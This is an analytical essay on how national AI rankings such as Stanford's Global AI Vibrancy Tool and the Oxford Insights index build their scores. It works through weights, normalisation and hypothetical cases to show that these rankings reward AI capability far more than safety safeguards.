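# National AI rankings that reward faster AI development

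## How national AI rankings are built

A national AI ranking ranks countries by a single score for how far each one develops artificial intelligence, uses it, or has the means to do either. Universities, consultancies, news companies and international organisations publish such rankings, most of them yearly. The economist Levy Yeyati (2025) observes in *Are we ready for AI?* that governments and development institutions increasingly use the results to judge national progress.

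A country's score is a composite index, a number that combines many measurements, called indicators. An indicator might be the number of supercomputers in the country or the amount private investors put into its AI companies in a year. Ranking makers usually group related indicators into pillars, such as research or infrastructure, and score each pillar before calculating the total.

The method is older than the AI rankings. In 1990, the United Nations introduced the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composite indices. According to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a country-level AI index in 2017, and Stanford's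 first AI Index report came out late that year.

### One invented country, step by step

Suppose a think tank wants to rank a fictional country, Ruritania, among thirty countries. It first needs to choose a concept to measure, and settles on "AI strength". The OECD advises index makers to define what they want to measure before they look at what data exist, and to separate inputs from outputs. For example, an index of innovation performance should count new products but leave out research spending, which is an input. "AI strength" is a loose concept because it could refer to either inputs or outputs.

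The think tank then picks three indicators: the capacity of data centres for AI, the number of AI specialists, and the share of major AI models that a public body tests before release. The first two are fairly easy to count. The third is harder, as measures of oversight generally are. An index maker can read the number of supercomputers off the public Top500 list, but grading a country's oversight of AI requires studying its laws and finding out whether anyone enforces them. The OECD warns that composite indices can lead to bad policy if their makers ignore whatever is difficult to measure.

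If Ruritania publishes no testing figures, the think tank can drop the country or estimate the missing number. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stanford's ranking, fills such gaps with the median of all countries. A government that kept no record of its testing would therefore get a middling score for testing.

The think tank then sets each indicator's scoring direction, which is whether a higher value raises or lowers the score. Here, higher values raise the score for all three indicators. If the think tank had chosen "serious accidents with AI systems" as an indicator, higher values would lower the score.

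Megawatts, people and percentages do not add up, so the think tank rescales them. The commonest method in AI rankings of this kind is min–max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100 and places the rest in between:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Finally, it gives each indicator a weight, which is the share of the total that the indicator can contribute, and adds up the weighted scores. The table compares Ruritania with a neighbour, Freedonia. The number after each arrow is the rescaled score.

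| Indicator | Lowest country | Highest country | Ruritania | Freedonia | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data-centre capacity (megawatts) | 100 | 2,100 | 1,700 → 80 | 900 → 40 | 50% |
| AI specialists per 100,000 workers | 20 | 120 | 70 → 50 | 70 → 50 | 30% |
| Major models that a public body tests before release | 0% | 80% | 8% → 10 | 72% → 90 | 20% |
| **Total** | | | **57** | **53** | |

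Ruritania's total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 57, and it ranks above Freedonia.

The think tank's weights did not come from the data. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method a maker uses to reach them, and equal weights are a judgement too. If the think tank gave each indicator a third of the weight, Freedonia would lead by 60 to 47. A ranking can also contain weights that its maker never stated. Adding the number of data centres alongside their capacity counts much the same thing twice, and weighting all indicators equally gives the most weight to the pillar with the most indicators.

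Because the indicator scores are added together, a surplus on one indicator makes up for a deficit on another, an effect statisticians call compensation. Ruritania tests almost none of its models but makes up the lost points with its data centres. One point for compute always counts as much as two and a half points for testing. If Ruritania stopped testing altogether, its total would fall by 2 points, which it could regain by adding another 80 megawatts of data centres.

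Makers can limit this offsetting with geometric aggregation, which multiplies the scores together, each raised to the power of its weight, so that a very low score drags the total down further. With the same weights, Ruritania then gets about 46 and Freedonia about 50. The OECD considers offsetting tolerable for purely economic indicators. But where an analyst holds that growth cannot make up for a loss of social cohesion or a damaged environment, the OECD finds both adding and multiplying unsuitable and points to methods that allow no offsetting. The same reasoning applies for someone who thinks that no quantity of data centres can make up for an absence of safety testing.

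Rescaling also makes a country's score depend on which other countries are ranked. Suppose a country with 8,100 megawatts is added and the ranges for the other indicators stay the same. Ruritania's compute score drops from 80 to 20, although its computing capacity has not changed, and its total falls to 27. Freedonia's total falls to 38, so the two neighbours change places because of a third country. A min–max score measures a country's position between the current lowest and highest values, so a country can lose points even while it grows.

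Ruritania therefore leads under the first set of choices but trails when the weights are equal, when scores are multiplied, or when the giant arrives. Because such choices can change the order, the OECD asks makers to recalculate their rankings under other reasonable choices and publish how far the ranks move. It still sees value in composite indices, which are easier to read than many separate figures and help citizens hold a government to account. It also acknowledges that there is no objective way to set weights, and accepts subjective ones if the maker shows how they were chosen and used.

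### Scoring direction depends on the concept

The maker of an index has to define what it measures before deciding whether an indicator should raise or lower a country's score. For example, higher electricity consumption raises the score in an index of industrialisation but might lower it in an index of climate protection, and neither choice is a mistake.

The same holds for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Fattorini and colleagues define AI vibrancy as "the level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country". A country with more supercomputers can sustain more AI activity, so compute rightly raises its vibrancy score. Nothing in the definition requires the activity to do people good, and "impact" covers harm as well as benefit. A higher score is therefore not evidence that welfare or safety has improved or worsened. Extra compute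 would raise the score by the same amount whether it ran a weapons programme or a cancer laboratory. Anyone who objects to scoring compute this way has to object to the choice of vibrancy as the thing to measure, or to readers who treat vibrancy as national success in general.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and safeguards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It includes a language model that outperforms its rivals in programming and mathematical reasoning, but not a program that only reads X-rays, however accurate. Most countries don't build frontier systems. According to The Indian Express' *What does the World Bank report say about India’s AI readiness?*, the World Bank separates adoption (using AI from elsewhere), adaptation (tailoring existing models to local needs) and frontier development, which includes advanced chips and computing infrastructure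 as well as new models. Rankings often reward all three in a single score, though a hospital buying a foreign diagnostic tool raises very different safety questions from a company training the world's strongest model.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. One example is a group using an AI system to design a pathogen, then releasing it and killing millions. Online fraud with AI does real damage, but on a far smaller scale. Because pathogens cross borders, the danger a country creates for the world is distinct from the danger its own population faces.

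Safeguards are the laws, oversight, testing, security and safety research that make harm less likely or less severe. One example is a rule requiring outside experts to check, before a model is released, whether it could help with biological weapons. A national AI strategy may contain such rules or only subsidies for data centres, but an indicator that records only whether a strategy exists gives both kinds of strategy the same score.

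### The main indices

Four rankings come up most often. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The latest edition, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), dates from November 2025 and uses data up to 2024. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promises an update by the end of 2026. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition ranks 195 countries, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), and uses 69 indicators, according to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the British news company Tortoise Media produce the other two.

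| Index | Edition | Countries | Indicators | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford) | 2025 | 36 | 42 in the 2024 edition | How much AI activity, development and impact does the country have? | Fattorini and colleagues; Stanford HAI |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | 2025 | 195 | 69 | How far can the government use AI to benefit the public? | Cruz; Credit Libanais |
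| AI Preparedness Index (IMF) | 2023 | 174 | 28 or 29, depending on who counts | How ready is the country to adopt AI and adapt to it? | Puerta Pereira; Levy Yeyati |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | 2024 | 83 | 122 | Which countries lead in AI investment, innovation and implementation? | Puerta Pereira |

Puerta Pereira classifies the first three as indices of AI development and adoption, and finds that Tortoise's also covers governance. Much of what these indices measure is capability inputs, meaning the compute, talent, investment and data that AI development and use rely on. A capability-building index is one in which a country's score rises mainly with its ability to develop or use AI. Other index makers rank countries on responsible AI or democratic values instead.

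In July 2026 a Chinese state research institute released an index of AI innovation that covers 46 countries with 41 indicators, as 刘 (2026) reports in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In its report, the institute also notes that AI-driven cyberattacks rose by 89% in 2025 and links the fast growth of frontier models to wider risk. None of the index's five headline dimensions, which run from basic support to international cooperation, is named for safety or risk. The Swiss business school IMD published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) in November. It covers 70 economies on 88 criteria, 37 of which come from a survey of executives, according to VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026).

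The rankings disagree about China's standing. The Chinese institute gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. Stanford's 2025 edition gives the United States almost the same score, 78.60, but China only 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Points in the two indexes aren't equivalent, and the data come from different years, but China appears much closer to the United States in the first index than in the second. The IMD ranking places China seventh.

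Levy Yeyati measured the disagreement across five indices, the four in the table and a broader digital index from the OECD. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. Stanford's scores correlate closely with Tortoise's (0.88), and Oxford Insights' with the IMF's (0.93), but the correlation between Stanford's and the IMF's is only about 0.32. He acknowledges that some of the gap comes from differences in country coverage and publication dates. The pairings still fit the questions in the table, which concern research and industry for Stanford and Tortoise, and institutions for Oxford Insights and the IMF. A finding about one of these indices may therefore not hold for another.

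### Two claims about the rankings

Critics make two claims against these rankings. The first is that a country can score high while contributing more to catastrophic risk. Compute, talent and investment earn points, and a country also needs them to build frontier AI. Because high scores on some indicators can offset low scores on others, a country with weak safeguards can still score well, as Ruritania does. Whether real high scorers are like Ruritania is an empirical question. They may not be, because countries with strong AI sectors may also have more safety researchers and more capable regulators.

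The second claim is that rankings encourage governments to race and the public to think of AI as a race between nations in which being first decides the outcome. Rankings are partly competitive by design, since a country can rise only if another falls. The press sometimes adds to this by describing the results as a race. In 2026 the consultancy BCG sorted more than 75 economies into six groups by their readiness for AI and their exposure to it. Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* presented the result as a race, even though the groups do not form a simple league table. One headline cannot establish that rankings change what governments do, and rivalry over AI might have grown just as fast without any published scores. The makers of the rankings say they want to help policymakers find effective policies and see where their countries fall short.

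## What Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool counts as success

Stanford's notion of vibrancy includes AI activity, development and impact, but it doesn't specify what a country has to do to score well. That depends on the indicators, their weights and the formulas, which Fattorini and colleagues set out in their November 2024 paper. Some of the weights may have changed since, because the November 2025 edition uses what they call a "streamlined indicator set".

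### From raw data to a total

The calculation has three steps. The team first turns each indicator into a score from 0 to 100, using the same min–max formula as in the Ruritania example. It then averages the indicators within each pillar. Every indicator has a weight between 0 and 10, written here as w:

pillar score = sum of (w × indicator score) ÷ sum of w

The total is a weighted average of the pillar scores, and each pillar has its own weight W, again between 0 and 10:

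total score = sum of (W × pillar score) ÷ sum of W

The eight pillar weights add up to 35. Research and Development has a weight of 10, or 28.57% of the total.

| Pillar | Weight (0–10) | Share of total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and Development | 10 | 28.57% | Publications, citations, patents, AI models, software projects |
| Economy | 8 | 22.86% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills, migration of specialists |
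| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.14% | Supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed |
| Policy and Governance | 4 | 11.43% | National strategy, AI laws, mentions of AI in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.71% | Submissions to six academic conferences |
| Education | 2 | 5.71% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public Opinion | 2 | 5.71% | Volume and tone of social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.86% | Balance of women and men among AI specialists |

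The most points an indicator can contribute is its share of the pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Private investment has 10 of the 63 units of weight in the Economy pillar, and Economy makes up 22.86% of the total. The country with the most private investment therefore gets 3.6 points from it, and the country with the least gets none.

Some indicators matter more than the pillar weights suggest. Eleven indicators share the points for Research and Development, but only three share those for Policy and Governance. As a result, having a national AI strategy is worth 4.4 points, more than private investment or the number of notable AI models (3.7). This indicator is a yes-or-no measure, so a government gets all 4.4 points as soon as it has published a strategy. Only exports of semiconductor parts and the computing capacity of a country's supercomputers are worth more, at 4.6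 points each.

In the 2024 edition, which used data for 2023, the United States came first with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17, the United Kingdom with 27.21 and India with 25.54. These totals use absolute figures, which favour large countries. In the tool's per capita view, Luxembourg leads with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

### How the team set the weights

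In its 2024 press release, Stanford HAI credited the weights to "a panel of experts". According to the paper, the panel consisted of four senior members of the AI Index team. Each assigned weights individually, and the team took the median for every pillar and indicator. The median limits the effect of one unusual opinion, but four colleagues are still a small group to decide what counts as national standing in AI.

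The four also had to consider both how relevant an indicator is and how good its data are, so a low weight doesn't always mean that they thought something unimportant. They judged Responsible AI to be relatively important for a country's vibrancy but gave it a weight of 2.

In the main text, the team attributes this low weight to data that covered some countries better than others. In the appendix, it says that the pillar may overlap with Research and Development. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's coverage table, which shows figures for all 36 countries on all six Responsible AI indicators since 2019. The overlap is a better reason, because a conference paper on fairness in AI could earn points under both pillars. The team also acknowledges that its few indicators for responsible AI do not fully represent the subject. It kept the pillar to stress the subject's importance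 and to encourage researchers to develop better measures.

Gaps in the data lowered other weights too. Diversity got a 1 because it had few indicators and low coverage. Infrastructure got a 6 partly because figures on data centres were missing. The team linked the Economy pillar's 8 to a lack of indicators on AI adoption. It had wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. Adoption therefore hardly counts in this ranking, though other rankings reward it heavily. Three of the 42 indicators, including the share of a country's foundation models that are openly accessible, have a weight of zero because too few countries had data.

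### What a halt to training would cost

Readers can use the published weights to calculate how certain events would change a country's score. The calculations in this case and the next two are not Stanford's, and they assume that everything else stays the same.

Suppose that a country leads the world in notable machine learning models, which the research organisation Epoch AI tracks. It also leads in foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and in the datasets and applications linked to them. The country then halts AI training for a year and drops from the top to the bottom on all four counts. Together, the four indicators have 18 of the 70 units of weight in the Research and Development pillar:

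loss = 100 × (18 ÷ 70) × (10 ÷ 35) = 7.3 points

That is more than the entire Responsible AI pillar is worth, so a country could go from last to first on every Responsible AI indicator in the same year and still end up with a lower total.

The United States would still rank first despite this loss, however. In 2023, it produced 61 notable models and China produced 15. If the United States had produced none, its total would have dropped to about 63 at worst. Assuming that no other country had more than 15, China would have become the leader in notable models, and its score on that measure would have risen from about 25 to 100 without producing any more models. That would have added 2.8 points to its total. Even if China had also gained every available point on the three foundation-model counts, its total would have reached only about 47.

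The United States could have slowed down partially without losing points on this indicator. With 16 notable models instead of 61, it would still have had the most and kept its score of 100, although China would have moved closer. A leader loses points only once another country overtakes it. Losing the full 7.3 points would therefore require a near-complete halt, and only a country that leads on all four counts could lose that much.

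The loss could be smaller for two reasons. First, only 42% of the countries had data on foundation models in 2023, and the team fills gaps with the median. If it treated a country's lack of new foundation models as missing data instead of a zero, that country would get a middling score. Second, companies could keep developing applications for older models during a halt. But investors and specialists might also leave, which would lower the Economy pillar as well. The 7.3 points follow directly from the weights, but the size of these other effects is guesswork.

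### Why standing still costs points

In the second case, the leading country has 100 units of supercomputing capacity, a second has 50, a third has 10, and the lowest has none. The leader then doubles its capacity to 200 while the others stay the same.

| Country | Capacity | Indicator score | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 → 200 | 100 → 100 | 0 |
| Second country | 50 → 50 | 50 → 25 | −1.2 |
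| Third country | 10 → 10 | 10 → 5 | −0.2 |

Capacity accounts for 10 of the 37 units of weight in Infrastructure, which makes up 17.14% of the total. A 25-point fall on the capacity indicator therefore lowers the second country's total by 1.2 points. The country would have to double its own capacity to keep its old score.

The leader gets no extra points for doubling its capacity because it already had 100. Its advantage grows only because the other countries' scores fall. If every country had doubled its capacity, no score would have changed. So the pressure to keep up falls mainly on the countries below the top, while the leader has to expand only if a rival threatens to overtake it.

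In 2023, private investment in AI companies was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026), citing the AI Index Report 2026, gives 2025 figures of $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion. Chinese investment grew by about 60% in those two years, but if the lowest country is at zero, China's indicator score would fall from 11.5 to 4.3, and its total by 0.3 points. The AI Index Report cautions that private investment understates China's spending, because much of the money there comes from state-directed funds.

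The effect can be larger in a year when no country has data for an indicator, because the team drops that indicator and spreads its weight over the others. This happened with semiconductor exports in 2023. If the other three Infrastructure indicators took over the weight, the second country in the table would have lost 1.6 points instead of 1.2.

Losses of this size matter little at the top of the ranking but a great deal in the middle, where scores are close. In the 2025 edition, South Korea came fourth with 17.24 points and the United Kingdom fifth with 16.64, according to Infobae. Brazil came sixteenth with 12.74, so the thirteen countries from fourth to sixteenth place were within 4.5 points of one another.

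The capacity indicator covers only supercomputers on the Top500 list. A company's unlisted data centre adds nothing to the score, however many AI models the company trains there. The tool rewards growth in compute but measures only part of the compute that frontier AI depends on.

### Public worry lowers the score

The Public Opinion pillar includes "net sentiment", the balance of positive and negative mentions in social media conversations about AI. It ranges from −100 (all negative) to +100 (all positive). Net sentiment has 9 of the pillar's 23 units of weight, so it can contribute up to 2.2 points to a country's total.

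Suppose the most favourable country has a net sentiment of +60 and the least favourable −20. A country at +40 then has an indicator score of 75. If its net sentiment falls to 0 after an AI accident or a public campaign about the risks, its indicator score drops to 25 and its total falls by 1.1 points, whether or not people have good reason to be worried.

The tool scores public optimism about AI as an advantage because Fattorini and colleagues regard public opinion as an influence on whether a country adopts and develops AI. They describe countries with positive sentiment as better placed to use AI for national development. Public worry can slow adoption, but it can also lead a parliament to pass safety rules, and an index that scores optimism as an advantage can't credit worry for that.

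Public alarm about AI can also raise a country's score. The pillar's other two indicators, worth 3.5 points together, are the number of posts about AI and the country's share of the worldwide conversation, and neither depends on whether people approve of AI. If an accident prompts enough people to post, the country could gain more from the volume of posts than it loses from their negative tone.

The team would have preferred opinion surveys, but found that they weren't always repeated every year and their questions changed over time. The latest edition still uses net sentiment, and India came second on it, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026).

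### Conference papers and laws

The index's Responsible AI pillar, where a reader might look for safeguards, has six indicators. All of them count submissions on responsible-AI topics to academic conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, which cover AI broadly, and FAccT and AIES, which focus on its ethics and social effects. NeurIPS submissions have the highest weight. The topics include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security and safety.

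These figures reflect a country's research, not whether its companies test their models before release, whether anyone inspects the tests, or whether a regulator could stop a dangerous system. A country would get no points under Responsible AI for requiring independent experts to examine every frontier model, but it could get all 5.7 points without any such rules if its researchers wrote enough papers. More research may lead to better safeguards later, but counting papers doesn't show whether it has.

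Fattorini and colleagues mention in their discussion of the 2023 results that the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit and was among the first countries to set up an AI safety institute. No indicator measures either. None of the three sub-indices the paper introduces (innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement) contains a Responsible AI indicator.

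Safeguards can earn points through the Policy and Governance pillar. A country can earn up to 4.4 points for the number of AI-related laws it passes and up to 2.6 for the number of times AI comes up in parliament. Neither indicator takes content into account, so a law that subsidises data centres counts the same as one that forbids training models above a certain size. If the most active legislature passed five AI laws in a year and the least active passed none, each law would be worth 0.9 points.

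A country can therefore gain points by slowing AI down, provided it does so by law. This weakens the claim that the index simply penalises caution. A strict law might still lose the country more points for models and investment than it gains under Policy and Governance. Since only the number of laws counts, a government would score higher with three minor acts than with one comprehensive, well-enforced act.

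The paper also argues that responsible practices make AI more acceptable to the public, and that this trust can lead to regulation and markets "more friendly towards AI". On this view, safeguards help AI spread as well as prevent harm. That may be true of much ordinary regulation, but the argument is less useful when the safest decision is not to build or release a system at all.

### In what sense the tool rewards speed

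Whether the tool rewards faster development depends on what "faster" means. Some indicators measure a level, such as the number of supercomputers a country has or the share of its workforce with AI skills. On these indicators, a country that reached a high level years ago scores the same as one that reached it last month.

Many more indicators measure what a country produces or attracts within a calendar year, including papers, patents, notable models, investment and new companies. By a rough count, these indicators make up 60 of the 100 points, depending on how one classifies a few doubtful cases, such as the number of AI projects on the software platform GitHub. Counting yearly output and investment rewards the pace of development directly, because a country that trained 60 notable models last year gets no credit for them this year and has to produce new ones to keep its score.

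Only one indicator, the AI hiring ratio, measures growth itself. It records how much the ratio of AI hiring to overall hiring changed in a year. In India, this ratio rose by 16.8% in 2023. A country that starts from almost nothing could outscore one that hires a large but constant share of AI specialists. The indicator is worth 2.2 points. The min–max formula also indirectly rewards growth in all the other indicators, because a country loses points whenever the leader grows faster than it does.

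The tool rewards a large and active AI sector, which may include rapid advances at the frontier, but none of its indicators measures how quickly AI systems become more capable. It counts each notable model once, so a country that produced one far more powerful model instead of ten modest ones would score lower on model output. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might well be more concerned about the one powerful model.

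### From refusing a single ranking to publishing one

When the tool was new, its makers declined to rank countries. Stanford HAI's *2019 AI Index Report* (2019) presented it as a way to compare 28 countries on 34 indicators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) called such comparisons "notoriously tricky", though it acknowledged that a single ranking was tempting. Readers could instead set the parameters themselves. The launch announcement, which appears in infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019), called this more useful than "an arbitrary single ranking of countries".

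Roger Swannell's web page *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* also preserves a fuller version of the team's explanation. Reducing many different measurements to one number involves difficult choices of method, and the result can be highly subjective or skewed. The team considered it "more responsible and useful" "for now" to let readers choose their own perspective.

An intermediate version of the tool, by Fattorini and colleagues, covered up to 29 countries and 23 indicators and still compared countries according to the user's preferences. In November 2024, Stanford relaunched the tool with 36 countries, a default set of weights and a published top ten, which it announced in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024). In the announcement, Nestor Maslej, who managed the AI Index project, said that stories about which countries lead in AI had become more prominent than ever, but that there was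 little data on where countries actually stood. He wanted the tool to help people "ground these geopolitical AI narratives in fact".

That is a serious argument for publishing figures, since people who are going to compare countries anyway may as well use data. It is a weaker argument for combining them into a single total, because the separate indicators would also have corrected false claims about who leads in patents or investment. The difficulty that the team described in 2019 also remains. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the rankings rely heavily on the weights, and that slight adjustments to them can significantly change the ranks of countries in the middle and lower tiers.

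Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026) and Infobae both list seven pillars for the 2025 edition. Talent is now one of them, and neither Education nor Diversity appears.

| Country | 2024 edition: rank and score | 2025 edition: rank and score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st, 70.06 | 1st, 78.60 |
| China | 2nd, 40.17 | 2nd, 36.95 |
| India | 4th, 25.54 | 3rd, 21.59 |
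| South Korea | 7th, 20.48 | 4th, 17.24 |
| United Kingdom | 3rd, 27.21 | 5th, 16.64 |

India rose one place while its score fell by four points, and South Korea rose three places with a lower score than before. This can happen because the scores are relative and the team revised the indicators between the two editions. The United Kingdom's score fell by more than ten points, but for the same reasons this is not evidence that British AI shrank. Some of the drop may reflect real changes, though readers can't tell how much from the two totals alone.

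Press accounts of the new edition do not always agree. Outlook Business reports 42 indicators in eight areas, which matches the older description on Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the data run to 2025, a year later than Stanford states. It also reports that India rose from seventh place in 2024, although Stanford's edition of that year ranked India fourth. The team may have recalculated earlier years with the new indicators, which would explain the different starting rank.

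### What the makers say in reply

Stanford mainly responds to complaints about the weights by pointing out that anyone can change them, using a slider from 0 to 10 for every pillar and indicator. Vanessa Parli, Stanford HAI's director of research, said that people differ on what defines a country's standing in AI and that the team built the tool to allow for this. She called the feature unique among national AI indices, but the team wrote in its own paper that Tortoise's index can also be customised.

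The sliders work well for readers who accept the indicators but would weight them differently. A reader who finds patents meaningless can set their weight to zero and see the new ranking at once. The sliders also make the team's judgements visible, which a fixed table of results would not.

The sliders help less when a user objects to the direction in which an indicator is scored. The lowest setting is 0, so a user can ignore compute but cannot make it count against a country. The sliders also cannot add indicators that the tool lacks. Raising Responsible AI from 2 to 10 increases its share of the total from 5.7% to 23.3%, but the additional points still go to countries whose researchers submit many conference papers. People who read only the published ranking get the default weights.

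The team also acknowledges limits in its data. LinkedIn, which supplies several of the talent indicators, has more users in some countries than in others. Six countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, fell short of the team's standard for data coverage. The team included them because of their strategic importance but warned readers to interpret their results cautiously. Only 55% of the indicators had data for Russia in 2023. Because an unusual year can distort a country's rank, the team also plans to introduce three- or five-year averages. With a simple three-year average, a one-year halt to training would lower the leader's score by about 2.4 points in each of three years instead of 7.3 points in one.

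Finally, Stanford HAI can reply that it describes AI activity and does not recommend more of it. The definition of vibrancy supports this reply, since a country can be vibrant without being safe or well governed. But Stanford HAI also presents the tool as a way to identify indicators that can "guide policy decisions" and as a source of insights for "fostering AI development". According to the 2024 paper, countries outside the top few are close together and can improve their standing through policies that strengthen their AI ecosystems. The paper adds that even modest investments in AI capacity could substantially change the order on the innovation sub-index.

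## What the Oxford Insights, IMF and Tortoise indices count as success

Oxford Insights measures readiness, or whether a government can put AI to use. The IMF measures preparedness, or whether an economy can adapt to AI. Tortoise measures capacity, or how much AI activity a country can sustain. A country with excellent government digital services but few AI companies would do badly on Stanford's tool, which mainly measures research and industry. It could do much better in the Oxford Insights and IMF rankings.

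### Readiness, preparedness and capacity

A country that wants AI to read X-rays in its public hospitals is ready if the health ministry can buy a suitable system, connect it to patient records and train the staff. It is prepared if radiologists who lose their jobs can retrain, patients can appeal against a wrong diagnosis, and regulators can act quickly when the system fails. It has capacity if its own researchers, companies and investors can produce such systems. A small, rich state could be ready without having much capacity if it bought the best foreign system and built nothing itself.

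Levy Yeyati draws a similar distinction between readiness, the ability to adopt AI, and preparedness, the ability to adapt to it. Having a data law and training AI researchers count towards readiness, while enforcing the rules and retraining displaced workers count towards preparedness. He finds that most indices mix the two, which makes their results hard to compare.

Estonia's rank varies widely depending on what an index measures. It ranks 5th in the IMF's index but 32nd in Tortoise's, according to Levy Yeyati. In Oxford Insights' 2025 edition it ranks 21st overall, with the world's highest score for the use of AI and digital services in government (99.63) but only 46.01 for developing AI and spreading it through the economy.

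None of these notions measures safety. Preparedness comes closest because it includes enforcement and protection for people harmed by AI. But retraining programmes that help radiologists find new work do not stop someone from designing a pathogen with AI.

### Oxford Insights before 2025

Until 2024, Oxford Insights measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. According to *Data Critique*, a web page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, Oxford Insights took simple averages at every level and weighted the three pillars equally.

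The technology sector pillar and the data and infrastructure pillar therefore supplied two thirds of the total score. The Government pillar, where a reader would expect to find laws and oversight, supplied the other third. A country with a strong technology sector and plenty of data could make up for weak oversight, just as Ruritania made up for its lack of testing.

The criticism that rankings treat capability as an unqualified good applies fairly well to these older editions. They measured whether a government could deploy AI, not whether deployment would do more good than harm. But much of the capability they rewarded was administrative, and would bring a tax office no closer to building a dangerous frontier model. Levy Yeyati mentions rules for handling data, procurement offices that can manage AI contracts, and civil servants who understand the basics of AI.

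### The new question in 2025

For the 2025 edition, Oxford Insights changed the question to how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. In the report, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) give three reasons. Public services are only one way for people to benefit from AI, and governments wanted broader advice. The third reason is that good outcomes are not inevitable and more capable AI creates problems "at a greater scale and severity", so a government's job includes limiting the harm AI does to individuals and society.

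Iida and colleagues also describe their framework as normative, meaning that it sets out what governments ought to consider, though governments can choose between binding laws and voluntary guidelines. Because the framework is normative, Oxford Insights can't say, as Stanford HAI can, that it only describes AI activity. Its defence is that it counts protection from harm as part of what a successful government does.

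The 69 indicators now form 14 dimensions within six pillars.

| Pillar | Inferred weight | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | A national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Compute, technical infrastructure, good and accessible data | 91.77 | 78.36 |
| Governance | 15% | Principles that protect rights and society, and their use in practice | 82.50 | 91.14 |
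| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | Testing and expanding AI in government, digital services | 92.87 | 49.02 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | The AI industry, skilled people, use of AI across the economy | 88.16 | 74.67 |
| Resilience | 10% | Managing social, economic and environmental effects, and risks to safety and security | 78.28 | 77.34 |

The report gives every country's pillar scores but not the weights. It also has no methodology annex, unlike the edition by Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023), *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*. The weights in the table are therefore an inference from the published scores. For the United States they give:

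0.10 × 92.50 + 0.25 × 91.77 + 0.15 × 82.50 + 0.15 × 92.87 + 0.25 × 88.16 + 0.10 × 78.28 = 88.37

The published total is 88.36. The same weights reproduce the totals of nine other countries to within 0.01 points and put the top thirteen countries in the published order. Wrong weights would be unlikely to fit this well. The calculations below rely on these weights.

With these weights, a one-point gain in AI Infrastructure offsets a loss of two and a half points in Resilience. The ratio between data centres and testing in the Ruritania example happens to be the same.

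### How far Governance and Resilience change the total

The Resilience pillar deals most directly with danger. It covers how a government manages the transition to widespread AI, including whether the government is "actively monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security". The pillar also covers social, economic and environmental effects, so its safety and security part makes up less than 10% of the total score.

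Governance adds another 15%, but it covers rights, public-sector practice and compliance with regulation in general. Even if both pillars count entirely as safeguards, they make up a quarter of the total. The AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar, which mostly measure capability, make up half.

Resilience has little effect on the top of the ranking. Removing it and scaling up the other weights leaves the same eight countries in the top eight. The United States and France remain first and second, and China remains eighth. The United Kingdom falls from third to fifth, and Denmark, which has the highest Resilience score in the world (90.01), falls from 11th to 14th.

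The effect is small partly because leading countries also do well on Resilience, where the United States ranks ninth and China eleventh. If the United States scored zero on Resilience, it would lose 7.8 points and come second with 80.5, just behind France's 80.8. If it also scored zero on Governance, its total would fall to 68.2 and it would rank 25th. A country with a strong AI sector could therefore neglect one of these pillars and drop only slightly in the ranking, but it would fall much further if it neglected both.

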